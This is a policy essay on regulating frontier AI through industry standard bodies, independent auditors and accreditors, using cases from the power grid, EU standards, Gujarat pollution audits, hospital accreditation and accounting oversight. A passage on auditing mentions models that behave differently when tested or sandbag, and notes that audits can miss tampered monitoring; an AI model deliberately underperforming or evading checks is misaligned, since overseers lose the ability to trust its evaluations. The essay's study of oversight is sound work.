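*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that frontier developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest. It therefore recommends that the law begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe and secure. Companies would work out how to comply while regulators watched them closely and built up expertise, and the rules would become more specific over time. Schuett and colleagues think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.

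Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, which no federal agency pays. He concedes that Congress could let an agency hire at such salaries, charge the industry for them and skip the usual rulemaking timetable, but says it has never given a direct regulator these powers. That slightly overstates the case, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale, though nobody there earns close to $1 million.

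A federal agency usually has to publish a draft rule, invite comments, respond to them and then defend the result in court, which can take years. An industry body can in principle change a test as soon as its experts agree on a better one. But even Thomas doubts that it would do so unprompted. He argues that without outside pressure, its best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop.

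### How the power industry writes its standards

NERC, the power grid's SRO, is a good test of these claims because it has written standards both with and without the force of law. The industry founded it in 1968, after a blackout across the northeastern United States, and for almost four decades its standards were voluntary. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while the alarm system in the local utility's control room was out of order. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators for the two governments found that the utility and others had violated several of NERC's voluntary standards, which might have contained the blackout if followed.

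Congress made the standards binding in 2005. Under the U.S. Code, a standard takes effect once FERC, NERC's supervising agency, approves it, and NERC can penalize companies that violate it. A new standard goes through roughly these steps:

1. A drafting team, made up mostly of engineers from the industry, writes a draft.
2. NERC publishes the draft for comment, and the industry votes on it. The voters belong to ten groups, such as transmission owners, power generators and large customers. A draft needs two-thirds of the vote, which NERC weights so that no group can win through numbers alone.
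3. NERC's board adopts the standard and files it with FERC.
4. FERC approves the standard if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition.
5. If FERC disapproves, it must send the standard back to NERC, because it has no power to rewrite the text. It can also approve a standard and order NERC to improve it.

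The rules for protecting power plants against cold took more than 14 years to pass through this system. In February 2011 a cold spell froze equipment in Texas and neighboring states, and millions of customers lost power. Staff from FERC and NERC investigated and recommended better preparation for winter, but NERC responded with voluntary guidance. Ten years later Winter Storm Uri hit the same region. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025).

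| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | Cold weather causes blackouts in Texas and the Southwest |
| January 2018 | Another cold spell in the South prompts work on binding rules |
| February 2021 | Winter Storm Uri |
| August 2021 | FERC approves the first cold-weather requirements, mainly for preparedness plans and sharing information |
| November 2021 | A staff report on Uri makes 28 recommendations |
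| October 2022 | NERC files its first standard devoted to protecting power plants against extreme cold |
| February 2023 | FERC approves that standard and orders changes |
| February 2024 | NERC files a second version |
| June 2024 | FERC approves the second version and orders five changes within nine months |
| November and December 2024 | The industry votes down two drafts of a third version |
| January 2025 | NERC's board bypasses the vote |
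| April 2025 | NERC files the third version |
| September 2025 | FERC approves it |
| October 1, 2025 | The present standard takes effect |

FERC's objections suggest why this took so long. It found undefined terms, broad exemptions and long compliance periods in the first version, according to *FERC Issues Order on Cold Weather Reliability Standards*. The second version still let an owner decline to install a protective measure for reasons including cost and "good business practices". The third dropped those phrases and listed the acceptable reasons. Every claim now needs outside confirmation, usually from one of NERC's regional bodies.

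An owner can still avoid the work by showing that its cost would force a plant to close early or stop a new one from being built. The Union of Concerned Scientists and a council of grid operators objected that these reasons were too subjective. FERC approved the standard anyway but ordered NERC to report on it every two years for a limited period. Owners get 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to add new measures, so some could still be doing this work in 2029.

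Texas moved much faster. In June 2021 the state legislature ordered its utility regulator to act, and by October the regulator had adopted a binding rule that required power plants to prepare before December. The rule was simpler than NERC's and covered only one state, but it shows that an ordinary public agency can adopt a rule years sooner than an industry body when legislators press it to act.

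NERC's experts had the knowledge they needed, since investigators had described in 2011 what freezes at a power plant and how to prevent it. The delay probably arose because many of the voters would have to pay for the new equipment. After the second failed vote, NERC's board used a special power to finish the standard without another vote. Members of the drafting team and the standards committee wrote the final text with NERC's staff and considered comments from the industry, according to NERC (2025). They finished in about three months, and the industry's engineers were just as useful once their employers could no longer veto the standard.

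NERC does support the claim about money, because electricity users fund it. It can pay for expertise without relying on contributions that members could threaten to withdraw.

The cold-weather standard also generally requires plants to be able to run at an "extreme cold weather temperature". The standard sets this temperature so that only 0.2 percent of winter hours since 2000 have been colder, or about four hours in an average year. Engineers can calculate the temperature for any town, but they can't prove that four hours is the right number, because a stricter rule would cost owners more and leave fewer people without heat. NERC proposed the figure, but FERC had to find it in the public interest before it became binding.

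### Late standards in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts from companies and elsewhere to the drafting committee.

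A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it complies with the matching parts of the law unless they have evidence that it doesn't. The European Commission first checks that the standard accurately reflects the law, as its *General FAQ* explains, and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which was current to October 2026. They had already told Euronews reporter Kroet (2025) that the work would probably run into 2026. In October 2025 their boards called for a small group of experts already active on the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They hoped to have the standards available by the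 last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees. Parts of the law also had no counterpart in existing international standards, which gives the committee a better excuse than the power companies had.

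The EU postponed parts of its AI law, partly because the private committee writing the standards had not finished them. A regulation adopted in May 2026 moved the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

The first harmonised standard took effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It covers the procedures a company should have for managing the quality of its AI systems. The other standards were still under development that month. In November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards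 for AI* (2026). The complaint that led to her inquiry was also about whether the committee's experts came from a wide enough range of backgrounds.

For general-purpose models, which include frontier models, the EU used a code of practice instead. The AI Office, part of the Commission, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Around a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups could comment, but the experts did not need to win an industry vote. They started work in September 2024 and published the code in July 2025, about two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

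The experts wrote the code in ten months, much faster than the standards committee worked, but they were writing for a few large companies, whereas the standards have to work for thousands of businesses in many industries. The code also has a weaker legal effect. The Commission presents it as a practical way to comply, but following it gives no presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

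The code, which independent experts wrote under a public agency, also leaves the thresholds largely to the companies. Its safety chapter requires each company to define levels of risk, say which ones it will accept and justify its choice. The AI Office can challenge these decisions.

### Pushing a slow body

FERC pushes NERC mainly by setting deadlines, which it can do under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization*. In June 2024 it gave NERC nine months to fix the cold-weather standard, and NERC filed the new version after nine and a half months.

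Strictly speaking, FERC can punish an inadequate response, although Thomas says it can't. The U.S. Code allows FERC to take "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to enforce an order, and under FERC's regulations this could end with NERC losing its certification. But no other organization is ready to replace NERC, so the threat is hard to believe.

FERC also has some control over how NERC makes decisions. In 2010 it ordered NERC to ensure that an industry vote could not block a change FERC had required. NERC's board used the resulting procedure in 2025. Without it, the nine-month deadline might have led only to a third failed vote.

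The SEC's power to change an industry body's rules matters most when a good rule would cost the members money. For most of its history, the New York Stock Exchange required its members to charge fixed commissions, which protected them from price competition. The SEC banned fixed commissions in 1975, after the members had resisted the change for years.

Courts limit the SEC's use of this power. In the 1980s the SEC barred stock exchanges from listing companies that reduced the voting rights of their existing shareholders. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule in *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1990). It held that the SEC had exceeded its authority by regulating corporate governance, which is traditionally a matter for the states. An AI law would therefore need to list the subjects on which the agency may write rules.

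The U.S. Code also gives the SEC 45 days after publishing a proposed rule change to approve it, reject it or open proceedings on whether to reject it, with a possible extension of another 45 days. A similar deadline for AI would stop a slow agency from delaying an improved test.

Thomas would combine the two powers for AI, letting the agency request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline set in law, then write its own if the response was inadequate. He notes that the SEC rarely edits rules directly, but the power can still be useful. As in the inspection model by DeMarzo and colleagues, an industry body may act early because it prefers its own version to the government's. This works only if the agency could write a decent rule itself, so it needs at least a small team that understands the tests.

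In Europe, the AI Act provides a comparable fallback by letting the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), which discusses a Commission proposal to replace the EU's 2012 law on standards, describes the introduction of such specifications into EU law as one of the difficulties with the present system. For high-risk AI, the EU gave companies more time instead of adopting common specifications.

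### Dividing the work for frontier AI

For frontier AI, Congress or a supervising agency should set the thresholds, and an expert body should write and update the tests. Employees of AI companies should help draft the tests, which will be worse without them, but their employers should not get a vote that can block a standard. NERC's engineers and the European code's drafters both worked faster when companies had no such vote.

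Accounting has a way of separating experts from the companies that pay for their work. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) describes how the accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 that was effectively a club. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a board replaced it, with full-time members who had left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. Gadinis thinks accounting solved "this exact problem" and that AI should copy the solution.

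However, accounting standards mostly specify methods, such as how a company calculates its profit. They don't set the minimum acceptable profit. The accounting board is therefore a good model for writing a bioweapons test, but a poor one for deciding how much extra risk of an epidemic the public should accept.

If the agency defines a threshold by its result, experts can improve the test without reopening the political argument. For example, the agency might limit how much a model can raise a novice's chance of success. The expert body could then change the task, the time limit or the number of participants as models improve. The agency would still have to check that each new test was no easier to pass than the old one.

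Regulators may not yet be able to choose a sensible number for some dangers, such as a model that deceives its developers. In those cases, the approach that Schuett and colleagues recommend is probably the best available. The law would state a principle, each company would propose and defend its own limit, and the agency would accept or reject it. Each company would strongly influence its own limit, so the agency should replace these limits with a common threshold once the tests are good enough.

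If SAFA starts work without government oversight, its founders will have to choose both the tests and the pass marks. The tests could still be valuable. When the grid standards became mandatory, NERC already had decades of voluntary ones to build on. It submitted 107 standards, and in 2007 FERC approved 83 but wanted changes to 56 of those.

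## Auditing companies and testing models

Once a standard exists, somebody has to check whether a company meets it. An evaluation tests a model, while an audit examines the company that developed it. In a government inspection, officials can do either without the company's permission.

The bioweapons test described earlier is an evaluation. An auditor would ask whether the company ran that test on the version it released, who approved the release and whether a thief could copy the model. A government inspector might ask the same questions, but a company that refused to answer the inspector would be breaking the law.

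A model can pass every evaluation while the company that runs it remains dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. A company may have a well-controlled public chatbot and an internal model with much wider permissions that no outsider has tested. It may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the test. Or it may protect its public service well but keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards.

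How much people can trust a check depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sees the results and who can demand access. The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertifies auditors every two years, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose certification. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, would have cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, so some auditors were evidently skipping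 measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to file this kind of audit and chose about half at random for a new system, which changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not replace the auditor.
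2. The auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

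The other factories kept the old system, and near the end of the experiment the engineers took readings at a sample of those too. The legal limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors in the old system reported that 93 percent of factories met this limit and that 73 percent had readings between 75 and 100 percent of it. The engineers found only 19 percent of factories in that range and 59 percent over the limit. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were inventing figures. A reading just under the limit clears the factory and presumably attracts less attention than a very low one.

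Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the readings in the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Some false reporting probably continued, since 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings in the new system fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers'.

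About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

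This makes sense because only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities over 70 percent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when it was no more than one and a half times the limit.

Because the four changes were tested as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little, since an unchecked auditor can keep the extra money and still invent the readings.

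An AI evaluator who hopes for another contract has the same reason to please the client. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, though they warn that their results may not hold in other industries. Several parts of the experiment would be hard to copy in AI.

Two AI testers can reach different results in good faith because one may be better at getting a model to show what it can do, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers. A bonus for accuracy, judged by comparing testers' results, could therefore penalize a tester for finding a danger that the other missed. A second team could still expose invented results by repeating a test exactly as the first team described, on the same version of the model.

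Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and, in the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms. Frontier AI has a handful of companies and few outside organizations that can test their models well, so random assignment would keep producing the same pairs. An auditor who has spent months learning how a company works is expensive to replace. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. An AI company may also have a good reason to reject a particular auditor, such as one that works for a competitor, whereas sampling a factory's waste water reveals few secrets.

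Factories knew when their auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody at the company wants it to. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately performs below its ability. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors look for sandbagging by examining the model's internal workings, which requires far more access than most evaluators get.

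### Hospital inspections by the Joint Commission

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, accepts private accreditation in place of a state inspection, a practice it calls "deeming." About three quarters of hospitals choose a private accreditor, and the Joint Commission has more than 80 percent of that market, according to *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018).

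CMS can test the accreditors by sending state inspectors to some of the same hospitals. GAO's *Medicare* (2004), a report by Congress's investigative office, examined the results for 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them between 2000 and 2002. The Commission had missed these problems, which included inadequate nursing and poor fire safety, at 123 of the 157 hospitals (78 percent). CMS had considered whether each problem was likely to have existed when the Commission visited, so the passage of time alone did not explain the difference.

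The Commission replied that the same hospitals had met 98 percent of Medicare's requirements (American Medical News, 2004). GAO accepted the figure but pointed out that one serious deficiency can endanger many patients. The Commission also objected that hospitals often fixed the problems it found before the state inspectors arrived, so it got no credit for finding them. This objection is fair, because GAO measured how many of the states' findings the Commission had missed but not how many problems the states had missed. Even so, hospitals with serious problems could clearly hold accreditation.

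CMS could do little about it at the time. A statute gave the Joint Commission a special status, so CMS could not put the Commission's hospital program on probation, as it could with other accreditors' programs. CMS had also cut its follow-up inspections from 5 percent of accredited hospitals to about 1 percent. Congress ended the Commission's special status in 2008.

This does not seem to have fixed the inspections. In fiscal year 2019, state inspectors found serious problems that the accreditor had missed at 42 percent of the hospitals they rechecked, according to CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026). The figure in GAO's earlier sample was 25 percent (123 of 500), though the two aren't strictly comparable because the 2019 figure covers all accreditors. CMS suspended these follow-up inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and still had not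 resumed them when it published new rules in June 2026.

Whether patients suffered is less clear. Lam and colleagues compared 4.2 million admissions of older patients across 3,337 privately accredited hospitals and 1,063 that relied on state inspection.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, 6 types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
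| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant, and they were in opposite directions. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those with other accreditors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* later compared the Commission with a competitor on 24 measures and found a significant difference on only one, about what chance would produce.

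Hospitals with private inspectors did about as well as those inspected by the state. Lam and colleagues present this as disappointing for accreditation, but it is mildly reassuring for delegation. The state-inspected hospitals were smaller and more often rural, and the researchers adjusted for this, but such adjustments are never perfect.

Other research is more favorable to accreditation. Pellegrini (2019), a surgeon who thought researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve, cited a count in which 135 of 170 published analyses favored accreditation or certification. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* reviewed 24 studies of patient outcomes; 15 found a benefit and 5 found none. Some of these studies compared hospitals that met more of the accreditor's standards with hospitals that met fewer, and a well-run hospital would probably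 meet more standards and have better patient outcomes even if accreditation had no effect.

GAO's findings and those of Lam and colleagues can both be right. A blocked fire exit hardly affects a hospital's death rate, because fires are rare, but it matters a great deal when one starts. Similarly, an AI company with poor security may go years without a theft, so a good safety record would not prove that its auditors were doing their job.

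The Joint Commission has a conflict of interest beyond its fees. Since 1986, it has had an affiliate that sells advice to hospitals (GAO, *Hospital Accreditation*, 2006). In a fact sheet on the new rules, CMS (2026) complained that accreditors often sold consulting to facilities just before inspecting them. Some accreditors warned facilities of the inspection date, against CMS policy, and some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare had expelled them for poor quality or safety.

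The rules, which take effect in June 2027, bar an accreditor from selling consulting to a facility before its first inspection, in the 12 months before a later one, or in response to a complaint. The ban covers practice inspections, according to a CMS (2026) press release. Employees with ties to a facility may not help inspect it. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* notes that facilities can still buy advice from other firms at any time. The rules came almost 20 years after GAO's report on the affiliate, and hospitals still choose and pay their own inspectors.

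CMS will also have officials watch accreditors' inspectors at work, and an accreditor that scores badly must publish a plan to improve. Inspectors will probably take more care while an official is watching. GAO raised this concern in 2004 about a trial in which the Joint Commission's own observers accompanied its inspectors. The rechecks in Gujarat were less prone to this problem because auditors did not know which readings the engineers would repeat.

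### What outsiders can see at AI companies

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had the same access as any customer, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few could test a model before its release, read its written reasoning or see internal documents. They worked under confidential contracts, and the companies had a large say in when testing happened and what the evaluators published. Most of them studied what models could do, and few looked at how the companies managed risk.

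METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, is among the best placed of these evaluators. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits in the field. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it uses free computing credits from them. But a company can influence an evaluator without paying it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it saw the model's reasoning and received some information about its training, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

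| Check | Who chooses the auditor or tester | Who pays | Who sees the full result | Who can demand access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The factory and the regulator | The regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The factory and the regulator | The regulator |
| Hospital accreditation | The hospital | The hospital | The hospital, the accreditor and CMS | CMS, if the hospital wants Medicare payments |
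| Outside evaluation of AI models | The AI company | The company, donors or the evaluator | The company and the evaluator | Nobody |

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, so that readers of an audit report can tell how much to trust it. The costs are their rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one model, some safeguards off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed models, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
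| 2. Moderate | Several months, with internal records, staff interviews and the ability to remove all safeguards | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years, with full access to every model and the right to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring system, collusion among several parties |
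| 4. Very high | Permanent monitoring by several independent teams, with checks on hardware and surprise visits | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends level 1 audits for all frontier developers and level 2 in the near term for the leading ones. It said in January 2026 that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027, and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from a larger market for audits. They acknowledge that the audits they sell now are weak, since a level 1 auditor relies largely on the company's own claims.

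Their payment rules seem too lenient. Only level 3 audits would have to be paid for by someone other than the audited company. Lower levels would rely on disclosure, and level 2 would also rely on auditors having other income and on waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit. But Gujarat's auditors lied about simple measurements even though certification and limits on repeat business were already in place. An auditor judging whether an AI company's safety culture is adequate could please a client without lying.

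The White House accord of September 2026 calls for an external auditor but does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai is right about this gap, although her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements.

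Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Once the audits start in 2028, these developers can no longer avoid a bad report by declining an audit. However, Gujarat's factories were also legally required to file audits, and that did not make the audits honest.

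Annual audits are also too infrequent for products that change every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days. They want an audit report to list the conditions under which it remains valid, and they want a new review after a major release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, such as the filters on a public chatbot.

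### Tests that need the government

A private evaluator can ask a model to design a nuclear bomb but usually can't tell whether the design would work. American law treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if whoever worked it out never had access to government files. The people who could grade the model's answer hold security clearances, and they aren't allowed to explain its mistakes to company engineers who don't have clearances.

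The government therefore has to control such a test. Experts with security clearances could question the model on a secure computer system and tell the company only whether it had passed. They could also help build a safeguard. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, worked with Anthropic on a filter that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced the filter in 2025.

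Private evaluators can do more in biology and cybersecurity, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers and public software. Even there, the government may know from intelligence which pathogens a hostile group is trying to obtain and would not want to name them in a public test.

Private-sector staff can run secret tests. Private contractors manage the main American nuclear weapons laboratories, whose scientists hold clearances under government rules. A private AI evaluator could work the same way if the government cleared its staff and gave it a secure place to work. The government would still decide who sees the secrets and what the testers may publish.

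The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests frontier models, is the obvious office to organize this. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. But the Commerce Department made CAISI responsible for unclassified evaluations when it reorganized the office in 2025. For tests that involve weapons secrets, CAISI needs help from agencies such as the Energy Department, which owns the nuclear laboratories.

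CAISI depends on the companies' consent, so it has no more power to demand a model than METR does. It is also exposed to pressure from politicians, just as a private tester is to pressure from clients. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as director after four days, shortly before the new agreements. The office had kept testing models even when observers expected the Trump administration to turn it away from safety, which suggests that its technical work is fairly resilient. But outsiders can't check secret results, so a second laboratory with cleared staff should repeat some of the tests.

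### Terms for private auditors

Private auditors can do most of the checking that does not involve state secrets. They can repeat a sample of a company's evaluations, compare its written policies with what its staff do, test its security and confirm that the model on sale is the one they examined. They are much less suited to catching a company that deliberately deceives them. An auditor who suspects that a company is hiding a model needs someone with the legal power to seize records, so the supervising agency should be able to take over at that point.

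Gujarat's payment rules would need some changes for AI. Companies should pay into a common fund, and the agency should assign each company a qualified auditor for several years at a fee that covers the work. A company could object to an auditor with ties to a competitor but could not choose the replacement. Cost is not a serious obstacle. At $1 million to $2 million each, level 2 audits of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $6 million to $12 million, less than 1 percent of FINRA's budget.

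Auditors should never sell advice to the companies they audit. CMS can limit its ban to certain periods because hospitals usually have about three years between accreditation inspections. An AI company that releases models throughout the year has no comparable gap, so consulting would always come shortly before some check.

The auditor also needs a legal right of access to every model that could do serious harm, including models that only employees use, and to the people who approve releases. The company has a legitimate interest in protecting its trade secrets, so it could let auditors read the most sensitive documents only on its premises and remove secrets from the public report. But it should not be able to veto the findings, and the agency should always receive the full report.

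Finally, a second team should repeat some of each auditor's tests without warning. Engineers in Gujarat repeated one reading in five, but CMS let its follow-up inspections fall to one in a hundred accredited hospitals and later stopped them. With only a few AI companies to cover, the agency could recheck part of every audit.

SAFA could adopt many of these terms by contract, without a law. Its members could pay into a fund, let an outside panel assign the auditors and give up any right to approve the reports. This would be a clear improvement on the evaluations of 2025, although a member that disliked its auditor could still leave SAFA.

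## Accrediting the auditors

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies behind the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Nobody has to approve the auditors, so a company could hire a firm that has never examined an AI model.

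An accreditor reviews an auditor's methods, staff and funding, observes some of its audits and re-examines others afterwards. If the work is poor, the accreditor can suspend the auditor or withdraw its approval.

But if AI companies pay the auditors and the auditors pay the accreditor, the accreditor loses income whenever it expels an auditor. Another body paid by the accreditor to check it would have the same conflict of interest. Somewhere in the chain there has to be a body whose funding doesn't depend on what it finds and that can put those it checks out of business.

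### Accountants before and after Enron

American companies that sell shares to the public must hire an outside firm to audit their accounts. From 1977 the accountants' professional association, the AICPA, ran a program in which the large audit firms reviewed each other's work about every three years. A Public Oversight Board of respected outsiders supervised the reviews, but the profession funded the board. In 2000 the board planned a special review of whether firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients, and the profession refused to pay for it.

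No large audit firm ever failed a peer review. A firm that reviewed a rival harshly could expect the same treatment in return, and all the firms wanted the public to trust audits. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and passed it. That December, Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt after hiding large debts from its investors. Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other services.

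Andersen lost its clients and collapsed in 2002. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* cites this as evidence that one fraud can destroy an auditor, a risk that ought to keep the others honest. That risk didn't keep Andersen honest, and its collapse made the threat less believable by leaving only four large firms. When prosecutors found in 2005 that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters, they settled for $456 million instead of putting the firm on trial, in part because a conviction might have destroyed it. Frontier AI has so few capable auditors that a regulator would have trouble making the threat believable from the start.

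Congress replaced this arrangement in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit under the SEC. The SEC appoints the board's five members, no more than two of whom may be accountants, and approves its rules and budget. The board is funded mainly by a compulsory charge on companies with publicly traded shares, so an audit firm can't cut its funding. Every firm that audits such companies must register with the board, which inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing these companies.

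The early effects were mostly good. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 law, and that they had been worse than those that stayed. The auditors who took over their clients were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) examined audits of companies' safeguards against accounting errors. Where inspectors had found more faults in these audits, the auditors later failed more clients, including clients whose accounts really were wrong. That makes it less likely that auditors were failing clients just to please the inspectors.

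Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, used a natural experiment. Foreign companies with shares listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but some governments, including China's, did not let the board's inspectors in. Auditors the board could inspect gave more warnings about failing companies and reported more weaknesses than auditors it could not. The two groups had not differed before inspections began. An accreditor therefore needs the right to inspect auditors, because registration alone achieves much less.

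Inspectors still find many audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion: 46 percent of those they examined in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat because the board picks many audits for being risky, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion.

The board has also had trouble with its independence. KPMG hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, which let the firm revise its files on those audits before the inspections. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case over this and cheating on training exams.

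Politicians have more influence over the board than the audit firms do. Three successive SEC chairmen, each with a new majority, replaced the board's leadership in 2017, 2021 and 2025. Jay Clayton, who replaced the whole board in 2017, now chairs the White House task force that agreed the December deadline with the AI companies. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the plan failed in the Senate.

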